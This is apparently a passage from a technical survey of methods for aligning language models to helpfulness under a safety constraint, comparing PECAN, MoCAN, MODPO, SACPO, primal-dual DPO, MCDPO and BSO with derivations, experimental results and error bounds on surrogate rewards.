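Huang and colleagues call their approach one-shot because only one training run follows the search for λ. Each of their models took about 15 hours to train on one 48-gigabyte graphics processor, while an earlier method that updates λ during training reportedly took 20 hours on a faster processor. But PECAN also needs the two component policies. If each took 15 hours, the first constrained model would take 45 hours, and a model for each further margin would take another 15. The saving is clearest for a developer who already has the component policies or wants to compare several margins.

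#### Policies with different KL strengths

A developer may want to reuse policies trained at strengths β_r and β_g that differ from each other or from the β intended for the final policy. In another appendix, Huang and colleagues adapt step 4 by multiplying each log-ratio, and d, by the strength of its own policy divided by β:

E_x[ log E_{y∼π_ref} exp( (β_r/β) log(π_r/π_ref) + λ( (β_g/β)(log(π_g/π_ref) + d) − b/β ) ) ]

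The score for new labels becomes β_r log(π_r/π_ref) + λβ_g log(π_g/π_ref). The experiments with PECAN used component policies trained with β = 0.1 and final policies trained with β = 0.1 or β = 0.025. In the second case, the log-ratios in the search are therefore multiplied by four.

A wrong value of β_g causes less error here than it did with fixed weights. Suppose the safety policy used β_g = 0.5, but the developer believes it used 1, so all its implicit rewards are calculated at twice their true size. For a margin of zero, the search gives λ = 0.305 instead of 0.61, and the product of λ and the safety reward is still correct. Any other margin is measured in the wrong unit, so a requested improvement of 0.277 produces a true improvement of only 0.139. The same shortfall occurs if DPO has inflated the safety log-ratios by a common factor, so calibration matters most when the margin is large.

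If β_r is wrong instead, the search adjusts λ and still meets the safety margin, but the resulting policy weights helpfulness too much or too little relative to staying close to the reference model.

### Predicted and measured safety

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on Alpaca-7b-reproduced, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions that gives both harmless and unsafe responses. They used PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which contains about 27,000 training pairs and 3,000 test pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. All experiments used a single safety constraint.

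The MoCAN experiments used the explicit reward and cost models from Dai and colleagues' project, with the sign of the cost reversed to give a safety score. After 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts were scored, a search found the λ that matched each of eight margins, and a model was trained for each λ. Two responses from each trained model to every unique test prompt were then scored.

| λ | Predicted change in safety | Measured change, 95% confidence interval |
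|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

The predictions are good. Six of the eight lie within the measured interval, though the last is at its upper end. In the other two cases, the model was safer than predicted. For the three largest values of λ, the middle of the interval lies slightly below the prediction, so a developer with a strict requirement should probably aim slightly above it.

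The same safety model helped to choose λ, label the training pairs and measure the result. The experiment therefore tests whether the calculation predicts how training will change that model's safety scores, not whether people would find the responses correspondingly safer.

The close match may also be partly luck. MoCAN used β = 0.1 in training. If the search for λ used the same value, score differences of several points would have put nearly all the weight on one stored response per prompt. Reweighting 128 responses can raise the probability of any one of them at most 128-fold, but the exact optimal policy may raise it far more. The stored samples would then underestimate the optimal policy's safety. Real training also does not fully reach the optimal policy, so the two errors may partly offset each other.

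Huang and colleagues did not test whether PECAN met its margins, on the grounds that it uses no reward or safety model. That reason is weak, because they could have scored PECAN's responses with the safety model they used for MoCAN. The two methods' scores may be in different units, but this would not matter for a margin of zero, which only requires the new policy to be at least as safe as the reference model.

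### PECAN compared with MoCAN

The comparison between the two methods instead used GPT-4-turbo to score each model's responses alongside those of the original Alpaca model. A larger λ generally made both methods' models safer and less helpful. MoCAN had the best trade-off of all the methods tested, including DPO and Safe RLHF, and PECAN did slightly worse.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of this difference to inaccurate log-ratios. As evidence, they use human labels on the test set to check the calibration of the explicit reward and safety models and of the log-ratios of the helpfulness and safety policies. The explicit models were better calibrated overall.

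This fits DPO's tendency to inflate some reward gaps and miss others. It also matters for two steps of PECAN, because the search for λ and the probabilities for the new labels both use the size of the log-ratios. However, the evidence does not show how much of the difference in performance comes from calibration, because the explicit models and the DPO policies came from different projects and the policies used low-rank adapters. A direct test would be to rescale the log-ratios on fresh comparisons, run PECAN again and see how much of the performance gap disappears.

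GPT-4-turbo's safety verdicts may measure helpfulness as well as safety. The system prompt asks the judge to evaluate safety, but the instructions that follow ask it to evaluate "the helpfulness and quality" of the responses, and then list 14 kinds of harm to avoid. They add that a response that is already safe should try to be more helpful. If a refusal and a helpful answer with a warning are both safe, these instructions favour the helpful answer. The safety win rates are therefore a poor substitute for checking the margin.

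*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* found a similar problem with GPT-4o-mini, which rated helpfulness and harmlessness on separate scales from 1 to 10. Across all methods and values of λ, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for dedicated reward and cost models. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of LARA's responses hardly changed with λ, although the dedicated models' scores changed a lot. The judge and instructions differed from those used for PECAN, but the result supports using separate safety labels when testing a constraint.

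### Later tests

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, used both methods as baselines for their own reinforcement learning method. They started from Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, and trained the baselines on PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows three of their seven safety tests and one of their seven tests of general ability. The safety figures are percentages of harmful prompts that produced a harmful response.

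| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | ALERT | GSM8K mathematics, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 7.5 | 34.2 | 3.8 | 75.4 |
| with DPO for safety only | 5.7 | 14.8 | 3.3 | 62.6 |
| with PECAN | 8.8 | 12.8 | 3.5 | 59.4 |
| with MoCAN | 6.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8 | 41.9 | 8.6 | 81.7 |
| with DPO for safety only | 18.3 | 40.9 | 9.6 | 80.7 |
| with PECAN | 18.5 | 45.4 | 8.7 | 82.9 |
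| with MoCAN | 17.8 | 41.3 | 8.6 | 81.7 |

PECAN reduced Llama's harmful responses on five of the seven safety tests, with by far the largest reduction on SORRY-Bench, but it lowered Llama's scores on all seven ability tests. It increased Qwen's harmful responses on every safety test, slightly on some and substantially on others, while Qwen's general ability changed little.

The results for safety-only DPO suggest an explanation. On Qwen, this training made the model less safe on four of the seven tests. A policy that has learned so little about safety cannot supply a useful implicit reward for it, and choosing λ well does not help if the reward is wrong. On Llama, DPO for safety alone and DPO for helpfulness alone each cut the mathematics score by more than 12 points, and PECAN cut it by 16. MoCAN also finishes with a DPO run but lost less than one point, so PECAN's larger loss may come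 from the component policies' scores and not from the final training. This is only a guess, because the two methods may have used different settings. Niu and colleagues did not test whether either method met its margin.

Even with more accurate scores, the one-shot approach could still choose the wrong λ, because its search assumes that training can produce any policy. The λ that is optimal over all policies may not be optimal over those that a particular network can represent. Suppose a network in the running example could raise or lower the probability of A but had to keep B and C in their original ratio of 3 to 2. The right λ for a margin of zero would then be 0.583 instead of 0.610. Using 0.610 would overshoot the margin by only 0.019, but a more restrictive network could miss it by more.

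No model in Huang and colleagues' MoCAN experiments fell clearly short of its predicted safety, which suggests that such errors were small or cancelled out in their setting. In principle, MoCAN and PECAN can also handle several constraints, each with its own λ, but the experiments used only one because suitable datasets were lacking.

LARA can be used to check λ separately from training. It samples several responses to each prompt from the unchanged reference model and returns the one with the highest value of r − λc, where c is the cost. In tests with Llama and Qwen models of about 3 billion parameters, values of λ below the calculated one exceeded the cost limit, while higher values met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. The same pattern appeared with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Picking the best of several responses only approximates sampling from the optimal policy,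 so the number of responses has to suit the chosen β. LARA uses explicit models and an absolute limit, but a developer could run the same check with log-ratios and a margin before PECAN's final training run.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) also applies constraints during generation, but describes an iterative search for λ as too computationally intensive at that stage. LARA avoids searching during generation by finding one λ in advance for all prompts, but a single λ can enforce the constraint only on average across them.

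If the trained model misses its margin, the simplest remedy is to measure the shortfall, change λ and train again. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes earlier work that repeats this process, alternating between training the policy for the current λ and updating λ. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) also updates λ during training. Such methods get feedback from the actual model but lose the one-shot method's main saving, and *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) warns that methods that alternate between policy and λ updates often fall short.

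## Adding one policy's implicit reward to another's training loss

PECAN needs a helpfulness policy and a safety policy before it can train the final model. A developer can skip one of them by training the final model directly on the labels for one objective and adding the other objective's reward to the loss as a margin. The margin can come from an explicit reward model or from a DPO policy's log-ratio. Three of the methods below have the same loss when the margin comes from a log-ratio, although their papers derive it differently.

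### The margin-shifted loss

Zhou and colleagues call their version multi-objective DPO (MODPO). It aims for the optimal policy π for a weighted reward w_r r + w_g g, which satisfies

w_r r(x,y) + w_g g(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Suppose the developer has preference labels for helpfulness and some model of the safety reward g. Solving for r gives

r(x,y) = (β/w_r) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − (w_g/w_r) g(x,y) + a term that depends only on the prompt

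The last term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. If Δ is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the loss for the policy in training is

L_MODPO = −E[ log σ( (β/w_r) Δ − (w_g/w_r)(g(x,y_w) − g(x,y_l)) ) ]

The second term inside σ is the margin. Without it, and with w_r = 1, this is ordinary DPO.

The margin changes the preference probability that the loss implies at the start of training. The table shows this effect for a pair in which 80% of judges find the chosen response more helpful, with β = 1 and both weights at 0.5. The first row is A against C in the running example.

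| Safety of the chosen response | Predicted preference for it at the start | Weight of the first update | Δ at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower by ln 8 | 89% | 0.11 | −0.347 |
| Equal | 50% | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Higher by ln 8 | 11% | 0.89 | 1.733 |

The margin makes the updates larger and raises the target when the objectives agree, and does the opposite when they disagree. In the first row, the predicted share of judges who choose A starts at 89%, but the actual share is 80%. With many labels, the updates from the 20% who choose C therefore outweigh those from the 80% who choose A, and training makes A less likely relative to C.

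This reversal needs labels in both directions. If the dataset has only one label for the pair, and it favours A, every update on this pair still raises A relative to C, however unsafe A is, and the margin only makes the updates smaller. Any shift towards C then has to come from other pairs, through the network's shared parameters. PECAN doesn't have this limitation, because it draws new labels from the combined score and can label C as the better response.

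### What MODPO achieved

Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on safety and on answering questions from a given Wikipedia text. In the main safety experiments, they trained a DPO policy for harmlessness on 10,000 pairs from BeaverTails, then used its implicit reward, a log-ratio, as the margin while training on helpfulness labels. They also used the harmlessness policy as the result for a helpfulness weight of zero, where the MODPO loss would divide by zero.

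In a controlled test, labels from two existing reward models replaced the human labels, and the same models scored the results. MODPO's trade-offs were at least as good as those of reinforcement learning on the weighted reward at both β = 0.1 and β = 0.5. MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness and reinforcement learning slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a model can easily learn to be harmless by refusing. At β = 0.5, MODPO had a larger advantage but also moved somewhat further from the reference model. When trained on the original human labels and judged by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, MODPO again had the better trade-offs.

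For question answering, the margins came from public explicit reward models for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, and the labels recorded people's overall preferences. MODPO beat reinforcement learning in all three combinations at a similar KL divergence. The reward models used for scoring included those that supplied the margins, and all were trained on the same dataset, so the scores measure how well each method optimised these models and not necessarily how good the answers were. When factual accuracy or completeness had a high weight, the policy sometimes just copied passages from the source text.

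MODPO also used much less compute. Training one policy took 4.0 GPU-hours on the safety task, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning, and 9.4 on question answering, compared with 34.0. These figures exclude training the margin model, which a developer trains once and reuses for every weighting.

In a further safety test, implicit and explicit margins performed about equally well. Implicit rewards are often less accurate on unfamiliar wording, but the margin only has to score the responses in the training pairs, and BeaverTails has both kinds of label for those same responses. Lin and colleagues also found little difference between implicit and explicit rewards on data similar to the training data.

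The method can work without human preferences. If coin flips decide which response counts as chosen, the best prediction for every pair is 50%, so the implicit reward gap must equal the gap in the margin rewards. Fisch and colleagues' reward model distillation has the same target. Zhou and colleagues used random labels to combine the three question-answering rewards. Flipping the coin only once per pair has the usual problem of one-sided labels, so flipping again each time the pair comes up in training would be safer.

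#### Weighting losses instead of rewards

A simpler approach trains on both sets of labels at once and weights the two DPO losses. MODPO consistently outperformed this approach in the controlled safety test. Zhou and colleagues suggest that learning from two noisy datasets at the same time is harder, but the methods also have different targets. Weighting the losses averages the judges' preference probabilities, while MODPO averages the rewards. With equal weights and β = 1 in the running example, MODPO's target puts the log-ratios of B and C both 0.35 above that of A, while weighting the losses puts them only 0.24 and 0.21 above it.

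The loss weights can also change during training. *MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) chooses them at every step so that the update favours objectives that seem far from their optimum and, where possible, improves all objectives. The paper presents this as a way to avoid the explicit reward models that MODPO requires, although MODPO's safety experiments used a DPO policy instead. On Gemma-2-2B, the method raised the net win rate (wins minus losses) against the best responses in the dataset by 2.3 percentage points, from 13.8%. The gain is small, but it was the only statistically significant overall gain among the methods tested on that model.

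### Training in two stages

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, reach the combined policy without an explicit margin. Their method, SACPO, first trains a helpfulness policy π_r at KL strength β. It then runs DPO on safety labels, with π_r as the reference model and a KL strength of β/λ. The proof that this gives the joint optimum takes two lines:

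π_r ∝ π_ref exp(r/β)

π* ∝ π_ref exp((r + λg)/β) = π_ref exp(r/β) exp(λg/β) ∝ π_r exp(g/(β/λ))

The last expression is the optimal policy for the safety reward alone, starting from π_r at strength β/λ. In the running example with λ = 1, we multiply the helpfulness policy (0.714, 0.214, 0.071) by the safety factors 1, 4 and 8. Rescaling the products to sum to 1 gives (0.333, 0.400, 0.267), the same policy we obtained earlier by mixing the helpfulness and safety policies with weights (1, 1).

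The second stage needs π_r but not the original reference model. This helps a developer who starts from a published DPO model whose starting checkpoint is unavailable, because the model's implicit reward cannot be computed without that checkpoint. The developer can still choose the KL strength of the safety stage. But if the β used to train the published model is unknown, so is λ, which sets the trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

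Each stage can also use its own prompts and type of label. For example, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a good or bad label for each response, not pairs of responses. The two-line proof requires the usual KL penalty, because other penalties don't turn a sum of rewards into a product.

#### Results and the choice of λ

Wachi and colleagues started from the same Alpaca-7B model and dataset as Safe RLHF, and used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' responses with those of the original model. They tested helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and safety on 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. In early experiments, safety-trained models had received implausibly high helpfulness ratings, which the researchers attribute to testing both qualities on the same dangerous prompts.

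DPO for helpfulness followed by DPO for safety beat Safe RLHF on both measures, as did KTO followed by DPO. DPO followed by KTO for safety did much worse, and the researchers could not explain why. The test sets are small. With 83 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, so close results are weak evidence of which setting is better.

SACPO has no step for finding λ. A developer could take the value from the search described in the previous section, or train at several values. Wachi and colleagues propose an option that takes less compute, P-SACPO, which runs the safety stage once with a deliberately large λ. It then takes a weighted average of the parameters of the resulting policy (weight q) and the helpfulness policy (weight 1 − q).

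Averaging the two policies' log-probabilities for whole responses in these proportions, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to one, would give exactly the optimal policy for q times the large λ, with helpfulness at full strength. The large λ was 10 in the experiments, so q = 0.25 would correspond to λ = 2.5. P-SACPO averages parameters instead, which only approximates this policy. The approximation may still explain why P-SACPO outperformed averaging a helpfulness policy and a separately trained safety policy, which weakens both objectives.

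#### Why order matters in practice

The factors in the proof can be multiplied in either order, so training for safety first should give the same policy. Wachi and colleagues found that the two orders usually gave comparable results but sometimes differed noticeably, especially when the second stage, which trained for helpfulness, used a strength of 0.01. They suggest that the differences may come from limits on what the model can represent or from errors in DPO training.

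Part of the difference may come from the settings. The objective that came first had a strength of 0.1 if it was helpfulness and 0.01 if it was safety. The two orders therefore have the same target only if both use 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.01 for safety. The run with the most noticeable gap used 0.01 for both, which gives helpfulness ten times as much influence as in any run that began with helpfulness.

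Early stopping alone cannot explain why the order of the two stages affects the result. If each response had its own adjustable score, a stage's updates would depend only on how far the policy had moved from that stage's reference, so each stage would add the same amount in either order. But a real network uses the same parameters for both objectives, so the second stage can change features that the first relied on. The second stage's data doesn't correct this, because its labels cover only the second objective. It is therefore sensible to measure both qualities after the second stage, and to try the other order if the first objective has suffered.

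### Updating λ during training

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* also trains a helpfulness policy first, then uses it while learning from safety labels. It works with a cost c, which is higher for more harmful responses, and aims for the optimal policy for r − λc. If y_s is the safer response in a pair and y_u the less safe one, its loss is

−E[ log σ( (1/λ) [ β log(π_r(y_u|x)/π_ref(y_u|x)) − β log(π(y_u|x)/π_ref(y_u|x)) − β log(π_r(y_s|x)/π_ref(y_s|x)) + β log(π(y_s|x)/π_ref(y_s|x)) ] ) ]

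This is the margin-shifted loss with safety labels and an implicit helpfulness reward as the margin. For each response, π_ref appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels and leaves

−E[ log σ( (β/λ) log(π(y_s|x)/π_r(y_s|x)) − (β/λ) log(π(y_u|x)/π_r(y_u|x)) ) ]

That is SACPO's second-stage loss. MODPO with an implicit helpfulness margin gives the same loss if helpfulness has weight 1 and safety has weight λ. If the helpfulness weight is below 1, the reference in the loss becomes a mixture of π_r and π_ref.

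The methods still start training from different models. SACPO continues from the helpfulness policy, while MODPO and primal-dual DPO return to the original model. In the running example at λ = 1, the predicted preference for C over A in the loss starts at 50% in SACPO and 80% in primal-dual DPO, although the target is 89% in both. The starting point probably matters more for prompts unlike those in the safety data. SACPO starts with what the model learned about these prompts in the helpfulness stage, whereas primal-dual DPO has to transfer this knowledge through the margins on safety pairs.

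#### The algorithm and its guarantee

After each training run, the algorithm measures the new policy's cost and adjusts λ:

1. Sample responses from the policy and ask several people whether each one is safe.
2. Convert the share of "unsafe" verdicts for each response into log-odds, and average these over the responses to estimate the cost.
3. Raise λ if the estimated cost is above the limit and lower it if the cost is below, keeping λ within a fixed range.
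4. Train again on the safety pairs with the new λ.

After K rounds, the algorithm returns one of the K policies at random. The paper proves that, with high probability, neither the loss in objective value nor the violation of the cost limit exceeds a term that shrinks as 1/√K plus errors from limited data. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, bounded rewards and costs, at least one policy with an average cost strictly below the limit, and a known upper bound on a quantity that limits λ. It also restricts each training run to policies whose implicit rewards stay within the assumed bounds.

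For a language model, the guarantee is mostly theoretical. Its data term grows with the square root of the number of possible prompt–response pairs, which is enormous for text. The cost estimate also needs many verdicts per response, because the log-odds are infinite if everyone agrees. A second version of the algorithm collects new comparisons and encourages the policy to explore responses the data do not cover. Its bound no longer depends on the original dataset, but it still depends on the number of possible pairs. The earlier warning in *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* that such alternating methods often fail to converge also applies here.

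#### The experiments

Most of the experiments fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4 instead of updating it, dropped the restrictions on the policies, and trained Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF. Explicit reward and cost models then scored the responses. On questions from TruthfulQA, the method did better than every other method tested. On PKU-SafeRLHF's test prompts, the versions with λ from 2 to 4 were about as good as P-SACPO and better than SACPO and PECAN, but worse than the third version of Safe RLHF.

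Primal-dual DPO's advantage over SACPO must come from the starting point, the learning rate or some other training detail, not from the loss. The SACPO model in the comparison used β = 0.1 and β/λ = 0.025, so its λ was 4, and primal-dual DPO with λ = 4 had the same target.

At λ = 3, training the helpfulness policy on 1% of the helpfulness data (about 270 pairs) instead of all of it lowered the final model's helpfulness score from 0.14 to −0.69 and raised its harmlessness score from 10.6 to 12.1. The helpfulness policy had probably learned little from so few pairs, yet the final model changed only modestly, so the margin may have mattered less than the safety labels in this setting.

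The adaptive version started from the policy trained at λ = 2 and ran for 20 steps, with an explicit cost model in place of human verdicts. The paper reports that it did much better than P-SACPO after less than an hour of training, but the paper's tables do not fit this claim. At its standard cost limit of 1.495, the adaptive version scored −3.0 for harmlessness and −10.0 for helpfulness. The fixed version with λ = 3 scored far higher on both, with the same scoring models and test prompts. Changing the limit from 1.495 to 1.5 raised the adaptive version's helpfulness score by 5.7 points, which suggests that the short adaptive runs were unstable. The results with fixed λ are better evidence for the loss, but they do not test whether the algorithm can find λ.

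### One model conditioned on each outcome

A developer can tell the model which objectives each response wins on, instead of combining the objectives into one reward. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does this with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Its method, multi-reward conditional DPO (MCDPO), adds a list of wins, losses and ties to the prompt, with one entry per objective.

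Suppose the first image in a pair is more attractive but the second matches the prompt better. The loss favours the first image under the condition "win on beauty, lose on match" and the second under the reversed condition. Ordinary DPO uses a single label for the pair, so it also trains the model away from whatever the rejected image did well.

Jang and colleagues used the original human label for each pair and four more comparisons made by scoring models. Their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 separate the effect of conflicting pairs from other influences. The table gives average win rates against the original model on six automatic measures. Each method used the same amount of training data.

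| Training pairs | Ordinary DPO | MCDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.7% | 81.1% |
| Only pairs on which the objectives agree | 78.7% | not tested |
| Only pairs on which they conflict | 59.0% | 77.0% |

MCDPO handles conflicting pairs much better than DPO does. But removing those pairs gives DPO most of the same benefit, if the dataset is large enough without them. MCDPO also includes an initial stage of training on preferred images, and this stage alone raised the average win rate to 75.4% on one test set.

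Users can change the balance between objectives when generating an image. The model predicts the next denoising step under "win" and "lose" conditions, and the difference between the two predictions steers the image. Asking for wins on all objectives gave a 91.8% win rate on beauty and 57.6% on match to the prompt. Asking only for beauty changed these to 95.8% and 49.3%, and asking only for a better match changed them to 76.5% and 59.0%. Each single-objective request therefore improved its own objective and worsened the other, but asking for a better match improved the match by only 1.4 percentage points.

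MCDPO's log-ratios are less suitable as rewards. Jang and colleagues argue that, at the optimum, the log-ratio under each condition equals a weighted sum of the separate rewards, with the sign of each reward set by the condition. Their proof assumes that the labels are noisy Bradley–Terry choices, but in the training data the condition fully determines which image is preferred. The labels can therefore show how two images rank under a condition, but not the size of any reward gap. The implicit rewards ranked between 55% and 66% of test pairs correctly, depending on the objective.

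Applying this to helpfulness and safety in text would be straightforward in principle, with "win, win" as the condition for ordinary use. But if the objectives disagree on every pair, as in the running example, that condition would never appear in training. The image model trained only on conflicting pairs performed well when given "win on everything", which is encouraging, but that experiment used no text.

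### Safety labels as the margin

If people have labelled each response as safe or unsafe, these labels can supply the margin without a safety model. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a penalty C from the helpfulness reward of every unsafe response. In the running example, if only A is labelled unsafe and C = 2, the optimal policy at β = 1 is (0.253, 0.560, 0.187). B is the most likely response, and it keeps its full advantage in helpfulness over refusal because both are labelled safe.

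Their derivation uses density-ratio matching, which fits a model to the ratio between two probabilities. One ratio is the probability that judges prefer the rejected response divided by the probability that they prefer the chosen one. The other is the policy's prediction of that ratio:

R = exp(−βΔ − C(s_w − s_l))

Here s is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. When the two ratios match for every pair, the policy is optimal for the penalised reward. A Bregman divergence measures the mismatch, and each choice of convex function gives a different loss. The logistic choice gives

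−E[ log σ( βΔ + C(s_w − s_l) ) ]

This is the margin-shifted loss with −Cs as the margin reward. Nguyen and colleagues show that an earlier method, SafeDPO, uses the same loss. SafeDPO's developers had added the margin without deriving it from the objective.

A large C makes training unstable, so in practice the method changes the data first. It swaps the labels when the chosen response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, and drops the pair when both are unsafe. The proof of optimality no longer applies to the changed dataset. Every pair with one safe and one unsafe response now favours the safe one, so no finite gap between them minimises the loss, and training pushes unsafe responses towards zero probability whatever the value of C. This suits a developer who wants to rule out unsafe responses, but C does not set a definite exchange rate. Training also excludes prompts with only unsafe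 responses, which may be the ones on which the model most needs training.

Nguyen and colleagues prefer a loss that gives extra weight to pairs in which the safe response wins. They tested it on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B with PKU-SafeRLHF, using explicit models to score helpfulness and safety. It outperformed Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO on both measures, and the gain was larger on the smaller model.

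The results depend on careful tuning. On Qwen, a penalty of 30 worked best, and safety fell at 40. The parameter that controls the extra weight worked best at 0.2, and both measures collapsed at 0.6. With the best settings, the published formula initially gives a pair with a safe winner and an unsafe loser about 10¹⁵ times the weight of a pair with equal safety labels. Unless the code limits these weights, the helpfulness comparisons would have almost no influence early in training.

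### Choosing a method

The table counts the models that a developer has to train for a helpfulness objective and a safety objective.

| Method | Models trained | Labels needed | Is λ fixed in advance? | Can the weights change after training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO | One margin model, unless one already exists, then one policy per weighting | Preferences for one objective, and preferences or an existing reward model for the other | Yes | No |
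| SACPO | A policy for the first objective, then one per λ | Separate labels for each objective, which can cover different prompts | Yes | Only by averaging parameters, as in P-SACPO |
| Primal-dual DPO | A helpfulness policy, then one policy per update of λ | Preferences for both objectives, and safe or unsafe verdicts on new responses | Not in the algorithm, but fixed in most experiments | No |
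| MCDPO | One | A win, loss or tie on each objective for every pair | It has no λ | Yes, by changing the condition |
| BSO | One | Helpfulness preferences, and a safe or unsafe label for each response | Yes, as the penalty C | No |

SACPO is probably the easiest to adopt, because its second stage is ordinary DPO with a different reference model and KL strength. It also works well with the λ search from the previous section. PECAN's final run trains on labels drawn from two sets of log-ratios, whereas SACPO can use the same λ with the original safety labels and only the helpfulness policy. Using SACPO saves no training, because the search would still need a safety policy or an explicit safety model, but it keeps one source of error out of the final labels.

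## How errors grow when implicit rewards are combined and optimised

The scores from single-objective policies contain errors, for the reasons given earlier, but the methods so far treat them as correct. Training a combined policy on these scores raises the probability of high-scoring responses, including those whose scores are too high. The harm depends on how large the errors are, which responses they affect and how far training moves the policy.

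### One wrong safety score

Suppose that in the running example the safety score is too high for A, the answer without a warning, and every other score is correct. The developer can compute only this faulty score, a surrogate for true safety. The table shows the combined policy at λ = 1 and β = 1, with changes in average safety relative to the reference model.

| Error in A's safety score | A: no warning | B: warning | C: refuses | Change in true safety | Change in surrogate safety |
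|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.267 | +0.277 | +0.277 |
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.254 | 0.170 | −0.127 | −0.051 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.128 | 0.085 | −0.477 | +0.097 |

An error of 1 makes A the most likely response and turns the gain in safety into a loss. Surrogate safety falls too, so the developer has some warning. With an error of 2, surrogate safety rises while true safety falls by more than half. The gap between the last two columns equals the error times the increase in A's probability, so the error is harmful only if training makes A more likely.

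Searching for λ partly corrects the smaller error. For a margin of zero, an error of 1 gives λ = 1.30, and the policy misses the margin by only 0.025. With an error of 2, the search returns λ = 0 because the helpfulness policy appears to raise safety by 0.042 on its own, when it actually lowers safety by 0.386.

### The stability theorem

Huang and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of damage. They measure a surrogate's error, ε_g, on pairs of responses that the reference model gives to the same prompt. For each pair, they subtract the true difference in safety from the surrogate difference and square the result. ε_g is the square root of the average of these squares. Shifts that depend only on the prompt cancel, so an implicit reward can have an error of zero even though its level is missing. In the example, an error of 1 on A affects a pair only when exactly one of the two responses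 is A, which happens half the time, so ε_g is √0.5, or about 0.707.

If π̂ is the optimal policy for the constrained problem with surrogate scores, its true safety satisfies

E_π̂[g] − E_π_ref[g] ≥ b − (1 + √(1 + χ²)) ε_g/√2

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence of π̂ from the reference model, which is the average of (π̂/π_ref)² over the reference model's responses, minus one. The paper defines it as half this number, so its formula looks different but is equivalent. The factor √(1 + χ²) arises because the average error under π̂ equals the average, under the reference model, of the error times the ratio π̂/π_ref. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the root-mean-square of the error times the root-mean-square of the ratio, both taken under the reference model, and the latter is √(1 + χ²).

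The bound is looser than it needs to be. Even if π̂ is the reference model itself, it allows a shortfall of 1.41ε_g, although the error then cancels completely. Applying the same inequality to the ratio minus one gives a tighter limit on how much the surrogate overstates the change in safety:

overstatement ≤ √χ² × ε_g/√2

For errors of 1 and 2 in the table, this limit is 0.076 and 0.574 respectively, which exactly matches the gaps between the last two columns. The published version allows shortfalls of 1.01 and 2.15.

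A similar bound limits the loss in the helpfulness objective, but unlike the safety bound, it requires the true constrained optimum to meet the margin when measured by the surrogate too. When the constraint is active, the true optimum meets the margin exactly, so even a small error in the surrogate can violate this condition. With an error of 1 on A, the true optimum for a margin of zero falls short by 0.013 on the surrogate scale.

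Collecting more comparisons reduces ε_g but not χ². If rewards are bounded, preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the pairs come from the reference model, the squared error of a maximum-likelihood reward model falls in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons. The χ² divergence depends on how strongly the developer optimises. In the error-free example, raising λ from 1 to 4 increases χ² from 0.11 to 2.61. Bounded rewards keep χ² finite, but the only general limit is exp(R/β) − 1, where R is the range of the combined score r + λg. With R = 2 and β = 0.1, this limit is about 485 million.

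### Errors on rare responses

An error on a response that the reference model rarely gives has little effect on an average over that model's responses. We can add a fourth response, D, to the example. It is as helpful and as unsafe as A, but its reference probability is only 0.001, and the other three probabilities are scaled down slightly. If the safety score of D is too high by 2 and all other scores are correct, ε_g is 0.089, about an eighth of its value for an error of 1 on A. The table shows the results at λ = 1.

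| β | Probability of D with correct scores | Probability of D with the error | Change in true safety | Change in surrogate safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 0.5% | +0.273 | +0.280 |
| 0.25 | 0.01% | 26% | +0.328 | +0.846 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002% | 99.9% | −0.829 | +1.167 |

At β = 0.1, the value in many of the experiments described earlier, the policy gives D almost every time. The KL penalty does not prevent this because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. Always answering D has a KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9, so the penalty is 0.69. This is less than the 1.31 by which D's inflated combined score exceeds those of B and C. By comparison, the chi-squared divergence of the same policy is 999.

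The search for λ would usually miss the problem too, because with 128 stored responses per prompt, 88% of prompts like this one would have no example of D. *Reward Bias Substitution* also warns that reweighting samples from the reference model is unreliable in such cases.

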